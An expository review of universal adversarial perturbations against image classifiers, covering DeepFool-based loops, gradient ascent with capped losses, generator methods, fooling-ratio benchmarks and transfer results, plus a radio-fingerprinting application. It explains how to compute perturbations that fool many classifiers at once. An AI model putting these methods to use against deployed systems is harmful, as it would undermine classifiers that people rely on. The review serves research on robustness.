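# Universal adversarial perturbations: gradient aggregation and the meaning of attack strength

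## What a universal perturbation is and how it is tested

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a small, fixed pattern of pixel changes that changes an image classifier's answer on most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). One of their patterns changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, on 78.9% of 50,000 photographs not used to compute it. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

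Researchers already knew how to compute an adversarial perturbation for a single image. A single perturbation that works on many images was new, and much research since 2017 has tried to make such perturbations stronger. That research raises the questions of how to compute them and what "stronger" should mean when the same perturbation is applied to a whole population of images.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

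An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns one score for each class. Its predicted label, $k(x)$, is the class with the highest score. A colour image at a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values. Most classifiers in this literature choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

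Training such a network requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an image whose label is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which converts the network's scores into probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability of $y$. If the network gives the right label a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01. At 1% the loss is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

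The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each quantity that could change. Training takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives one number per pixel value. The number's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss, and its size shows how much a small change would affect the loss. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient quickly with backpropagation, the same procedure used in training.

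### Attacks on a single image

The simplest use of that gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

The sign step ignores the sizes of the slopes, but it would be the best possible step if the loss were exactly linear in the pixels and the only limit were a cap on the change to each one. Because each pixel is capped separately, changing every pixel by the full amount would increase the loss the most. Linearity also explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. For a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, a sign step raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with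 the number of pixels even though the cap on each pixel stays the same. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$ on the scale the network used for its inputs, Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for an example photograph. Deep networks are only approximately linear, and the approximation tends to get worse as the image moves away from its starting point.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short sign steps and recomputing the gradient after each of them:

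$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" in PGD's name is on the negative of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and they called PGD a "universal" adversary for that reason. Their "universal" refers to the range of attacks that PGD represents, not to one perturbation for all images. The evidence came from only two datasets of very small images,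 handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), but it gave a workable definition of a strong attack on a single image as one that reaches a high loss within a given budget $\varepsilon$, close to the highest that gradient-based attacks can reach.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change that alters the label, without fixing a budget. If the scores are linear in the pixels, a flat boundary separates the image's current class from each rival class. The distance to that boundary is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, and the smallest label-changing step goes straight to the nearest boundary. Real boundaries curve, so DeepFool approximates them with flat ones at the current point, steps to the nearest, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the perturbation by 2% to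 push the image across the boundary.

DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but the perturbations it finds are small. On GoogLeNet their average length was 0.19% of the length of the image, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool because it uses Euclidean length, which DeepFool tries to minimise and FGSM does not. FGSM also had to use one $\varepsilon$ for the whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

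All three methods compute a new perturbation for every image, and each time they need the gradients of the network or of a substitute. A universal perturbation is computed in advance, so the attacker only has to add it to each image. An attacker who cannot compute gradients during the attack can still use it.

A universal perturbation generally has to be larger than a per-input one to do the same damage. At the same $\varepsilon$, it can never do more damage than the best per-input attack, because the per-input attacker can choose the same pattern. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) noted in *Universal Adversarial Training* that earlier universal perturbations on ImageNet had $\varepsilon = 10$ on the 0–255 scale, while per-input attacks with $\varepsilon = 2$ were often enough to degrade an ordinary classifier considerably.

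### One perturbation for a whole distribution

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of natural images, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation. What the attacker would like to solve is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. In words: find the pattern, within the budget, that changes the label of a randomly drawn image with the highest probability. The original problem was slightly more modest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked for any $\delta$ within the budget that reaches a target probability, and they stopped their algorithm once it got there on the images at hand. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on hidden triggers in neural networks, still states the definition in that threshold form.

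An attacker cannot maximise this probability directly. One obstacle is that the attacker has only images drawn from $\mu$, not $\mu$ itself. A harder one is that the predicted label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary, then changes abruptly. A function that records whether the label has changed therefore has zero gradient almost everywhere, so its gradient cannot be used to choose a direction for the perturbation.

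Hence the second form, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed and most later methods share:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The $n$ training images replace the distribution, and the loss replaces the change of label. The loss has a useful gradient even when no label is close to changing, so an attacker can maximize it with the same tools used to train networks. (The first universal algorithm added up DeepFool steps image by image instead of using such a loss.) *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the network's own prediction on the clean image as $y_i$. This removes the need for human labels and keeps the second form consistent with the first, which also compares the network's prediction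 on the perturbed image with its prediction on the clean one.

With 1,000 classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means the original label still has more than half the probability, so the prediction has not changed. A loss above 6.9 means the original label has less than a thousandth of the probability, so some other class must have more and the prediction has changed. Between those values, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction has changed.

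The larger problem is that the loss has no upper limit. For example, one perturbation might drive a single image to a loss of 90 and leave nine others at 0.1, for an average of about 9.1, while another brings all ten to a loss of 8. The first has the higher average loss, even though it fools one image in ten and the second fools all of them. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues capped each image's loss at a constant $\beta$, which they described as a better surrogate for misclassification. Liu and colleagues used $\beta = 9$. With that cap, the first perturbation averages 0.99 and the second still averages 8, so the second correctly ranks higher. Since 9 is above 6.9, the cap only affects images that the perturbation has already fooled.

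The cap does not address the other substitution, which is the use of $n$ images in place of a distribution. A perturbation can fit the images used to compute it and work less well on new ones. This difference is the generalisation gap, and it was small in the first experiments. On GoogLeNet, the perturbation changed 80.8% of labels on its training images and 78.9% on new photographs.

### Fooling ratio, white-box tests and transfer

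The standard measure of success is the fooling ratio, the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[k(x_i+\delta)\neq k(x_i)\big].$$

The sum counts the images whose label changes, and $m$ is the number of test images. The ratio estimates the probability in the first form of the problem. It does not depend on whether either label was correct, so it is not an error rate. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy under attack, and neither figure can be calculated from the other without more data.

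A white-box test measures the fooling ratio on the model whose gradients (or decision boundaries, in the case of DeepFool steps) produced the perturbation. For universal perturbations, even this tests generalisation, because the images are new. A transfer test also changes the model. The attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and tries it on another, as someone without access to the target's weights would have to do. Transfer is usually harder, by an amount that depends on the pair of networks. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG19 had a fooling ratio of 77.8% on VGG19 itself, 73.5% on VGG16, which has nearly the same design with fewer layers, and 53.6% on GoogLeNet.

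"Average" has two meanings in these papers. In a white-box table, it is usually the mean over several perturbations, each tested on the network used to compute it. In a transfer table, it is the mean for one perturbation across all the networks, often including the surrogate, the network used to compute that perturbation. The transfer average is normally far lower, and including a strong white-box result on the surrogate can raise it.

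### The standard protocol

Most papers run roughly the same test. Liu and colleagues, who introduced stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), a way of pooling many gradients into one step, describe it fully:

- Draw 10 images at random from each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet training set, 10,000 in all, and compute the perturbation from these.
- Limit the change to any pixel value to $\varepsilon = 10/255$, about 4% of the range from black to full brightness.
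- Measure the fooling ratio on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.
- Do this for five networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152.

The sample sizes and the budget come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who chose a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale so that the perturbation would be far smaller in magnitude than the images and almost invisible. With 50,000 test images, the random choice of test set adds little noise. For a fooling ratio of 80%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. The random choice of training images and the order in which the algorithm visits them can add more noise.

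The protocol also leaves other choices open, and these can affect results more than noise does. The first paper tested CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and got 93.3%. Liu and colleagues list that figure under AlexNet in their white-box comparison, where they copied the figures for older methods from the original papers. Their transfer table gives 86.53% for the same method with AlexNet as both surrogate and target. On ResNet152 the corresponding figures are 84.0% and 79.39%. Different pretrained weights or a different implementation could account for such gaps. Whatever the cause, beating a copied figure by two or three points is weak evidence that a new method is better, and a comparison in which one group runs both methods on the same networks deserves more trust.

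The five networks date from 2012 to 2015, and all are convolutional, meaning that they process an image by sliding small filters across it. They are still the common benchmark. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), which computes perturbations without training photographs, uses the same five and describes them as the common choice for methods of its type. It adds four more networks (DenseNet121, MobileNet-v3-Large, ResNet50 and Inception-v3), which are also convolutional. Keeping the old set makes results from 2025 roughly comparable with those from 2017. However, a high score on the standard test is evidence about a narrow, ageing family of classifiers, and transfer within that family may be weak evidence of transfer to models of a different design.

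## 2017: adding up DeepFool steps, image by image

The first algorithm for universal perturbations builds the pattern one image at a time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2017, start with a perturbation of zero and add it to a training image. If the label changes, they go on to the next image. If it doesn't, they run DeepFool from the perturbed image to find a small further change that alters the label, and they add that change to the perturbation. Then they project the result back to the budget and continue. With $k$ for the predicted label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\Pi$ for the projection, the procedure is:

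```
δ ← 0
while the fooling ratio on the training images is at or below the target:
    for each training image x:
        if k(x + δ) = k(x):
            r ← smallest change such that k(x + δ + r) ≠ k(x)   (DeepFool)
            δ ← Π(δ + r)
return δ
```

The algorithm needs no loss function because it directly checks whether labels change. It skips images whose labels the current perturbation already changes, so no single image can dominate as one can with an uncapped average loss.

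Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not prove that the loop ever reaches its target. Each step is computed for one image, so a step that fools the seventh image can move the third back to its original label. The projection can also undo a step. DeepFool looks for a change of small Euclidean length, which puts most of the change on the pixels with the steepest slopes, and when the budget caps each pixel separately, the projection cuts back those pixels first. Finding the smallest change for each image is a non-convex problem, so DeepFool solves it only approximately. There may also be no perturbation within the budget that reaches the target.

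The algorithm stops once it meets its target, so the fooling ratio it reaches is only a lower bound on what the budget allows. It is also slow, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to running DeepFool on each image. In 2018 they replaced the loop with gradient ascent on a loss.

### White-box results, few images and transfer

The table gives the fooling ratios for the standard budget and sample sizes. The last column averages the paper's transfer results on the five networks other than the surrogate.

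| Surrogate | Training images | New images | Mean on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 49.9% |
| ResNet152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 47.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| VGG16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 62.4% |
| VGG19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 61.3% |

Later papers use five of the white-box figures as a baseline: 93.3, 78.9, 78.3, 77.8 and 84.0%, which average 82.46%. The 93.3% figure is for CaffeNet, although some tables list it under AlexNet.

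Which network is easier to fool depends on how the budget measures the perturbation's size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran the algorithm with a limit of 2,000 on the perturbation's Euclidean length, about 4% of the length of an average image. The fooling ratio rose to 90.3% on VGG16 and fell to 85.6% on CaffeNet, which had been the easier of the two to fool under the other budget.

The method weakens quickly with fewer training images. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on just over 30% of new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called this remarkable, and it is for so little data, but it is far below the 78.9% reached with 10,000 images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ran the public code with 128 images and got a fooling ratio of roughly 20% after about ten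 minutes. From the original paper's graph, they read that the method needs around 3,000 images to reach 60%. The small generalisation gap in the table was measured with 10,000 images, so it is weak evidence about smaller training sets.

Transfer between networks ranged from 39.2% (GoogLeNet to VGG16) to 74.0% (CaffeNet to VGG-F). The two surrogates with the lowest white-box ratios, VGG16 and VGG19, produced the perturbations that transferred best on average. Six networks are too few to establish a rule, and VGG16 and VGG19 are very similar, which raises both their averages. Still, the attack with the highest white-box ratio was one of the weaker attacks on other networks.

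### Why one pattern can fool many images

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of length 2,000 fooled the network on 85% of new images, while a random vector of the same length fooled it on 10%. For most images, random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label. Summing the per-input perturbations for all the training images also worked far less well than the algorithm, so it matters that the loop computes each step from the current perturbation.

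Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for an explanation in the shape of the decision boundary. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses, so it points along the boundary's normal near that image. If the normals near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as the random noise needed to fool the classifier. It works at a tenth of that length, which suggests that the normals are related.

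To test this, the group computed the smallest perturbation for each of many validation images on CaffeNet. Each perturbation is a normal to the decision boundary. The group scaled these normals to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix, whose singular values measure how much of its content lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie on one line, so only one singular value differs from zero. For random columns, the singular values decline slowly. For CaffeNet they declined quickly, which means that the normals lie mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the roughly 150,000 of the pixel space.

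The group then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular directions and added it to images not used in the calculation. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, against 10% for a random vector from the whole space, so the shared subspace accounts for part of the effect. The algorithm raises the rate from 38% to 85% by choosing a particular direction. The paper leaves open why such a good direction exists.

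A follow-up by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, put the explanation into theorems and found the first version wanting. Suppose that the boundary near each image is flat, that every image lies at distance 1 from it, and that all the normals lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. Then there is a perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{p}$$

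such that, for all but a share $p$ of images, either $\delta$ or $-\delta$ changes the label (here $e \approx 2.718$). The theorem has to allow both signs because a flat boundary stops an image on one side only. With two balanced classes and a linear classifier, any single perturbation can fool at most one of the classes.

The bound grows with $\sqrt m$, while the random noise needed grows with the square root of the full number of dimensions. This difference would explain small universal perturbations well if $m$ were small, but $m$ is 999 for a linear classifier with 1,000 classes. Fooling 85% of images could then take a perturbation about 350 times as long as the distance to the boundary, whereas the figures for CaffeNet imply that a perturbation of length 2,000 is only about 40 times that distance. For deep networks $m is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the bound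 even looser. The flat model is therefore compatible with small universal perturbations but doesn't predict them.

The second theorem adds curvature. Imagine moving from an image sideways, parallel to the nearest piece of boundary. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary bends around the image, as the wall of a round room bends around someone standing inside, the image soon crosses it, and does so whether it moves left or right. Suppose there is a subspace of $m$ dimensions in which the boundary bends this way, with curvature of at least $\kappa$, near almost every image and along most directions. Then a universal perturbation exists with length of about

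$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

Both terms shrink as the curvature grows. The proof also gives a recipe, since a random vector from the subspace should work.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small network, with the CIFAR-10 photographs. They estimated the boundary's curvature near 100 images, averaged the estimates and kept the directions of greatest average curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, though they were only a fifth as long as the noise needed to fool most images. The DeepFool loop did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled a smaller share, which is the best evidence that curvature adds something the flat model leaves out. The evidence for ImageNet is thinner and consists of cross-sections of the boundary,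 which curve strongly along a universal perturbation and look nearly flat along random directions.

The curvature account fits several other observations:

- Different shuffles of the training images gave different perturbations for the same network, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. A subspace with many suitable directions would allow this.
- Retraining helped little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes on images that included ten universal perturbations, and a newly computed perturbation still fooled 76.2%, down from 93.7%. A second round brought the ratio back up to 80.0%. Closing off some directions leaves others.
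- The subspaces computed for two different CIFAR-10 networks shared several directions, and directions computed on CaffeNet were usually curved for VGG16 as well. That would explain transfer.

Other researchers took up the argument. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) simplified the analysis to one boundary per class, separating that class from all the others, and agreed that the curved directions are largely shared across images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, reports that most of a universal perturbation's energy lies in the shared directions of high curvature. But it cautions that an image's vulnerability depends on its distance from the boundary, and a curved boundary need not be nearer than a flat one. In neural networks the curved directions are also the vulnerable ones, which the review treats as an observed correlation.

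### Singular vectors and generators

Three other methods from 2017 appear beside the DeepFool loop in later comparison tables. SV-UAP, by Khrulkov and Oseledets, ignores the predicted labels and tries to disturb a hidden layer, one of the network's intermediate stages. For a small perturbation, the change in the output of layer $i$ is approximately $J_i(x)\delta$, where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. The method looks for the perturbation that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of images:

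$$\max_\delta \sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \varepsilon.$$

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. Storing that stack for a batch of 64 images on VGG19 would take about 30 terabytes, so the method instead repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose, which backpropagation software can do directly. When the budget limits how much each pixel can change, each repetition ends by replacing the vector's entries with their signs, so every pixel changes by the full amount allowed.

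With 64 images and a budget of 10, SV-UAP reached fooling ratios of 52% on VGG16, 60% on VGG19 and 44% on ResNet50. Sixteen images were enough for 56% on VGG19. With more images, the ratio levelled off at about 63%, well below the 77.8% that the DeepFool loop reaches with 10,000. SV-UAP is stronger than the DeepFool loop when the attacker has a few dozen images, but weaker when the attacker has thousands. Early layers, which detect edges, generally gave the best perturbations, and the perturbation from VGG19 fooled VGG16 more often than VGG16's own did (60% against 52%). *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends this approach by limiting how many pixels may change.

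The remaining two methods train a generator, a second neural network whose output is the perturbation. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) had already tried this. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP; Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) feeds the generator one fixed random pattern, scales its output to the budget, adds it to training images and adjusts the generator's weights until the classifier errs. Since the input never changes, the result is again a single perturbation, and the attacker can discard the generator afterwards. GAP searches over the generator's weights, while the DeepFool loop searches over the pixels.

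With a budget of 10, GAP fooled 83.7% of images on VGG16 and 80.1% on VGG19, 5.4 and 2.3 points more than the DeepFool loop. It fooled 82.7% on Inception-v3, but Poursaeed and colleagues could compare that only with the loop's figure for GoogLeNet, an earlier version of Inception. Under the Euclidean limit of 2,000, GAP beat the loop on VGG16 and VGG19 but not on ResNet152, where it fooled 79.5% of images and the loop fooled 88.5%.

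*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator to produce many universal perturbations, each from a different set of ten random numbers. The training objective has two parts. The fooling part is $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original answer. This term is very large when $q$ is near 1 and close to zero when $q$ is small, so, like the skipping rule in the DeepFool loop, it concentrates training on images that are not yet fooled. The diversity part rewards the generator when two of its perturbations lead the classifier to different outputs on the same image.

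The two parts conflict. On ResNet50, raising the weight on diversity from low to high cut the fooling ratio from 89.0% to 76.3% but spread the perturbed images over more classes. Mopuri and colleagues weighted the parts equally in their main tests and averaged results over 100 perturbations per network. NAG reached 90.4% on GoogLeNet and 87.2% on ResNet152, both above the DeepFool loop. On VGG16 it reached 77.6% against the loop's 78.3%, but that difference means little because individual NAG perturbations varied with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. NAG also needs plenty of data, and with 1,000 training images it reached only 61.5% on ResNet152. Training one generator against four networks at once improved transfer to three others, from 71.3% for the best single surrogate to 76.4%.

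Comparisons of these figures in later papers can be unreliable. The white-box table of Liu and colleagues lists NAG's 96.44% under AlexNet, although it is a CaffeNet result, and GAP's 82.7% under GoogLeNet, although the network was Inception-v3. It also lists SV-UAP's results, which used 64 images, alongside results that used 10,000. The table is good enough to show that fooling ratios on these networks have risen a great deal since 2017, but not to rank the early methods.

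### A radio application in 2025

The DeepFool version is still used, although it no longer tops those tables. In December 2025, Ma, Zhang and colleagues used it in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* to attack classifiers that recognise a radio transmitter by the tiny distortions its hardware leaves in the signal. Their version of the algorithm accepts any method that pushes a sample across the boundary, and it limits the number of passes so that it stops even if it doesn't converge. They chose DeepFool because it searches for the boundary effectively and is deterministic, giving the same perturbation under the same conditions. Neither reason implies that it produces the strongest perturbation, but repeatability is very useful in an experiment that compares several classifiers, days and sets of devices.

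The classifiers had to tell ten transmitters apart. Ma and colleagues computed the perturbation on a different network from the one they attacked, using separately collected data. At a thousandth of the signal's power, it made one classifier misidentify 88.2% of transmissions. In a harder test that also changed the devices and the day and required the attack to run in real time, another classifier misidentified 81.7%. Both figures are error rates against the true transmitter, not fooling ratios.

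Per-input attacks were stronger at equal power. At a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, their success rate was close to 100% on two of the classifiers, compared with about 80% and 60% for the universal perturbation. Adding power raised the universal attack's success rate only to 90%, because a powerful enough perturbation made the classifier attribute every transmission to the same device, which was correct for one of the ten transmitters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen a milder form of this on ImageNet, where their perturbations pushed most images into a few dominant classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the images that really belong to those few hardly affect the success rate.

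## 2018 to 2020: gradient ascent on the average loss

The DeepFool loop has no overall objective, since each step is computed for a single image. In a November 2018 preprint, published at AAAI in 2020, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the loop with the standard method for training networks. They increased the average loss over the training images, using gradients from small batches. A month later, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) described a very similar attack as part of a defence.

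### One step per batch

The attacker draws a batch $B$ of training images, adds the current perturbation $\delta$ to each, and computes how every image's loss would respond to a change in $\delta$. The average of these gradients sets the next step:

$$g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x_i \in B} \nabla_\delta L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big).$$

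This is PGD's update with the average gradient of a batch in place of a single image's gradient. Each batch starts from the perturbation the previous batch produced. Liu and colleagues call this method stochastic projected gradient descent (SPGD). In their tests it goes through 10,000 images 20 times in batches of 250, for a total of 800 steps of 1/255 each. Ten steps in the same direction take the perturbation at a pixel from zero to the limit of 10/255, so most of the 800 steps revise earlier ones.

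Each step takes little compute because the network can process a whole batch at once and needs only one gradient per image, whereas DeepFool handles images one at a time and may need several rounds for each.

Using the sign of the gradient is convenient but not essential. Shafahi and colleagues compared four update rules on a network that classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6%, sign steps to 13.8%, gradient steps with momentum to 13.1%, and Adam, a common training method that rescales each coordinate's step, to 13.3%. Sign steps and Adam converged faster and depended less on the choice of step size.

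These updates use the capped cross-entropy loss, $\min(L, \beta)$. Its gradient is zero above $\beta$, so an image whose loss exceeds the cap stops contributing to the update until changes in the perturbation bring its loss back below $\beta$. The DeepFool loop similarly skips images that are already fooled. On Inception-v3, with five random sets of training images, a cap of 9 produced a stronger attack than no cap.

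### Three images and one pixel

A toy case shows how the two methods differ and where the cap helps. Suppose every image has a single pixel and the budget is 1, so $\delta$ is a number between −1 and 1. There are three training images, A, B and C. The perturbation fools the model on A and B when $\delta$ is at least 0.9, and on C when $\delta$ is at most −0.2. No value works for all three, so the best possible fooling ratio is two thirds.

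The DeepFool loop starts at 0 and visits A, B and C in that order. The 2% overshoot makes no difference here. The loop moves to 0.9 to fool A, which also fools B. To fool C, it then has to move down to −0.2, where A and B are no longer fooled. The pass ends with one image fooled, and the next pass repeats the same moves. The outcome depends on which image comes last. If C comes first or second, the pass ends at 0.9 with two images fooled.

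Gradient ascent requires a loss for each image. Let all three losses be 1 at $\delta = 0$. The losses of A and B rise with slope 1 as $\delta$ increases, and the loss of C rises with slope 1 as $\delta$ decreases. The average loss is then $1 + \delta/3$, which increases with $\delta$. Ascent on all three images together therefore ends at $\delta = 1$ with A and B fooled, which is the best possible result.

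If C is instead more sensitive, its loss is $1 - 5\delta$, with a floor at zero because cross-entropy cannot be negative. The average slope at the starting point is then $(1 + 1 - 5)/3 = -1$, so ascent moves to $\delta = -1$, where C has a loss of 6 and A and B have a loss of 0. This is the highest average loss within the budget, but the perturbation fools the model only on C.

| $\delta$ | Images fooled | Average loss, equal slopes | Average loss, steep C | Average loss, steep C, cap of 2 |
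|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | C | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| −0.2 | C | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | none | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | A and B | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

With a cap of 2, C's contribution to the average stops growing exactly when the perturbation fools it, so one image can no longer produce a high average by itself. The highest average is now at $\delta = 1$, and the objective ranks the perturbations correctly.

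But the cap doesn't change the slope at zero, where ascent starts. C is below its cap there and its gradient is five times as large as A's or B's, so ascent on all three images still moves the perturbation in the negative direction. At −0.2, C reaches its cap and stops contributing, while the gradients of A and B point back toward zero. The perturbation hovers there with one image fooled. To reach the better solution, it would have to cross the dip at 0.2. Shafahi and colleagues list convergence guarantees among the advantages of their method, but when a loss surface has several peaks, such guarantees don't ensure that ascent reaches the highest one. Real perturbations have about 150,000 values to adjust, which leaves far more ways around a dip than a single pixel does, so actual runs won't necessarily stall this badly.

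(Batches of a single image would escape the trap. A sign step has the same size however steep the slope, so A and B would outvote C. But sign steps on such noisy gradients do harm of their own.)

The level of the cap matters too. A cap of 9 would change nothing in the example, because the loss of C never exceeds 6. On ImageNet, with a cap of 9, the ascent keeps raising an image's loss until the original label has a probability of about one in 8,000, long after the prediction has changed. Raising the loss of such an image from 7 to 9 adds as much to the objective as raising the loss of an unfooled image from 0 to 2.

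Mummadi and colleagues set their cap much lower, at $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$, so the attack gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 20%. They used a cap for the same reason, to prevent what they call a "winner-takes-all tendency". A low cap has the opposite weakness, which is that the attack can stop pushing an image before fooling it. This happens because a class with a probability of 20% can still be the top class if the other 80% is spread over many classes. In the example, A and B reach a loss of 1.61 at $\delta = 0.61$, well short of the 0.9 needed to fool them.

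Whatever the cap, some sets of images have no single perturbation within the budget that fools them all, so the attacker has to give up on some of the images.

### Against the DeepFool loop

Shafahi and colleagues compared their method with the DeepFool loop, using the loop's public code, by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the validation images. Both methods used the same 5,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 10 and ten passes through the data.

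| Network | Clean accuracy | After the DeepFool loop | After gradient ascent | Time, DeepFool loop | Time, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet) | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% | 9,856 s | 482 s |
| VGG16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 6,076 s | 953 s |

Gradient ascent did more damage than the DeepFool loop in the same number of passes, even though each DeepFool pass took six to twenty times as long. The comparison doesn't show how much damage the loop would have done with more passes or with the 10,000 images used in the original experiments. Gradient ascent's lead varied on smaller problems. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool loop reduced accuracy to 20.0% and gradient ascent reduced it to 13.9%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

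Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy because the fooling ratio also rewards a perturbation for correcting the network's mistakes.

The best source for fooling ratios under one protocol is the transfer table of Liu and colleagues, who ran the DeepFool loop and SPGD on the same five networks with 10,000 training images and the standard budget. The means below are unweighted averages of their figures.

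| Surrogate | DeepFool loop, white-box | SPGD, white-box | DeepFool loop, mean on the other four | SPGD, mean on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.5% | 96.0% | 30.5% | 46.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 74.5% | 90.7% | 45.7% | 63.0% |
| VGG16 | 76.7% | 93.5% | 40.1% | 54.2% |
| VGG19 | 77.8% | 92.9% | 40.9% | 54.3% |
| ResNet152 | 79.4% | 90.8% | 52.5% | 62.4% |
| Mean | 79.0% | 92.8% | 41.9% | 56.1% |

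SPGD leads by about 14 points on both the surrogate and the other networks, and it leads in all 25 pairings of surrogate and target. In the same test, the generator method GAP averaged 78.9% on the surrogate and 50.7% on other networks. It matched the DeepFool loop on the surrogate and transferred better.

There is little reason to think this table overstates SPGD's performance, because SPGD was the baseline that Liu and colleagues wanted to beat with their own method. They may have understated the DeepFool loop, which averages 79.0% in their table and 82.5% in the originally published figures, but SPGD is ten points ahead even of the published figures. Two groups working separately have now found a large gain from the change of method, which makes it one of the better-supported improvements in this literature.

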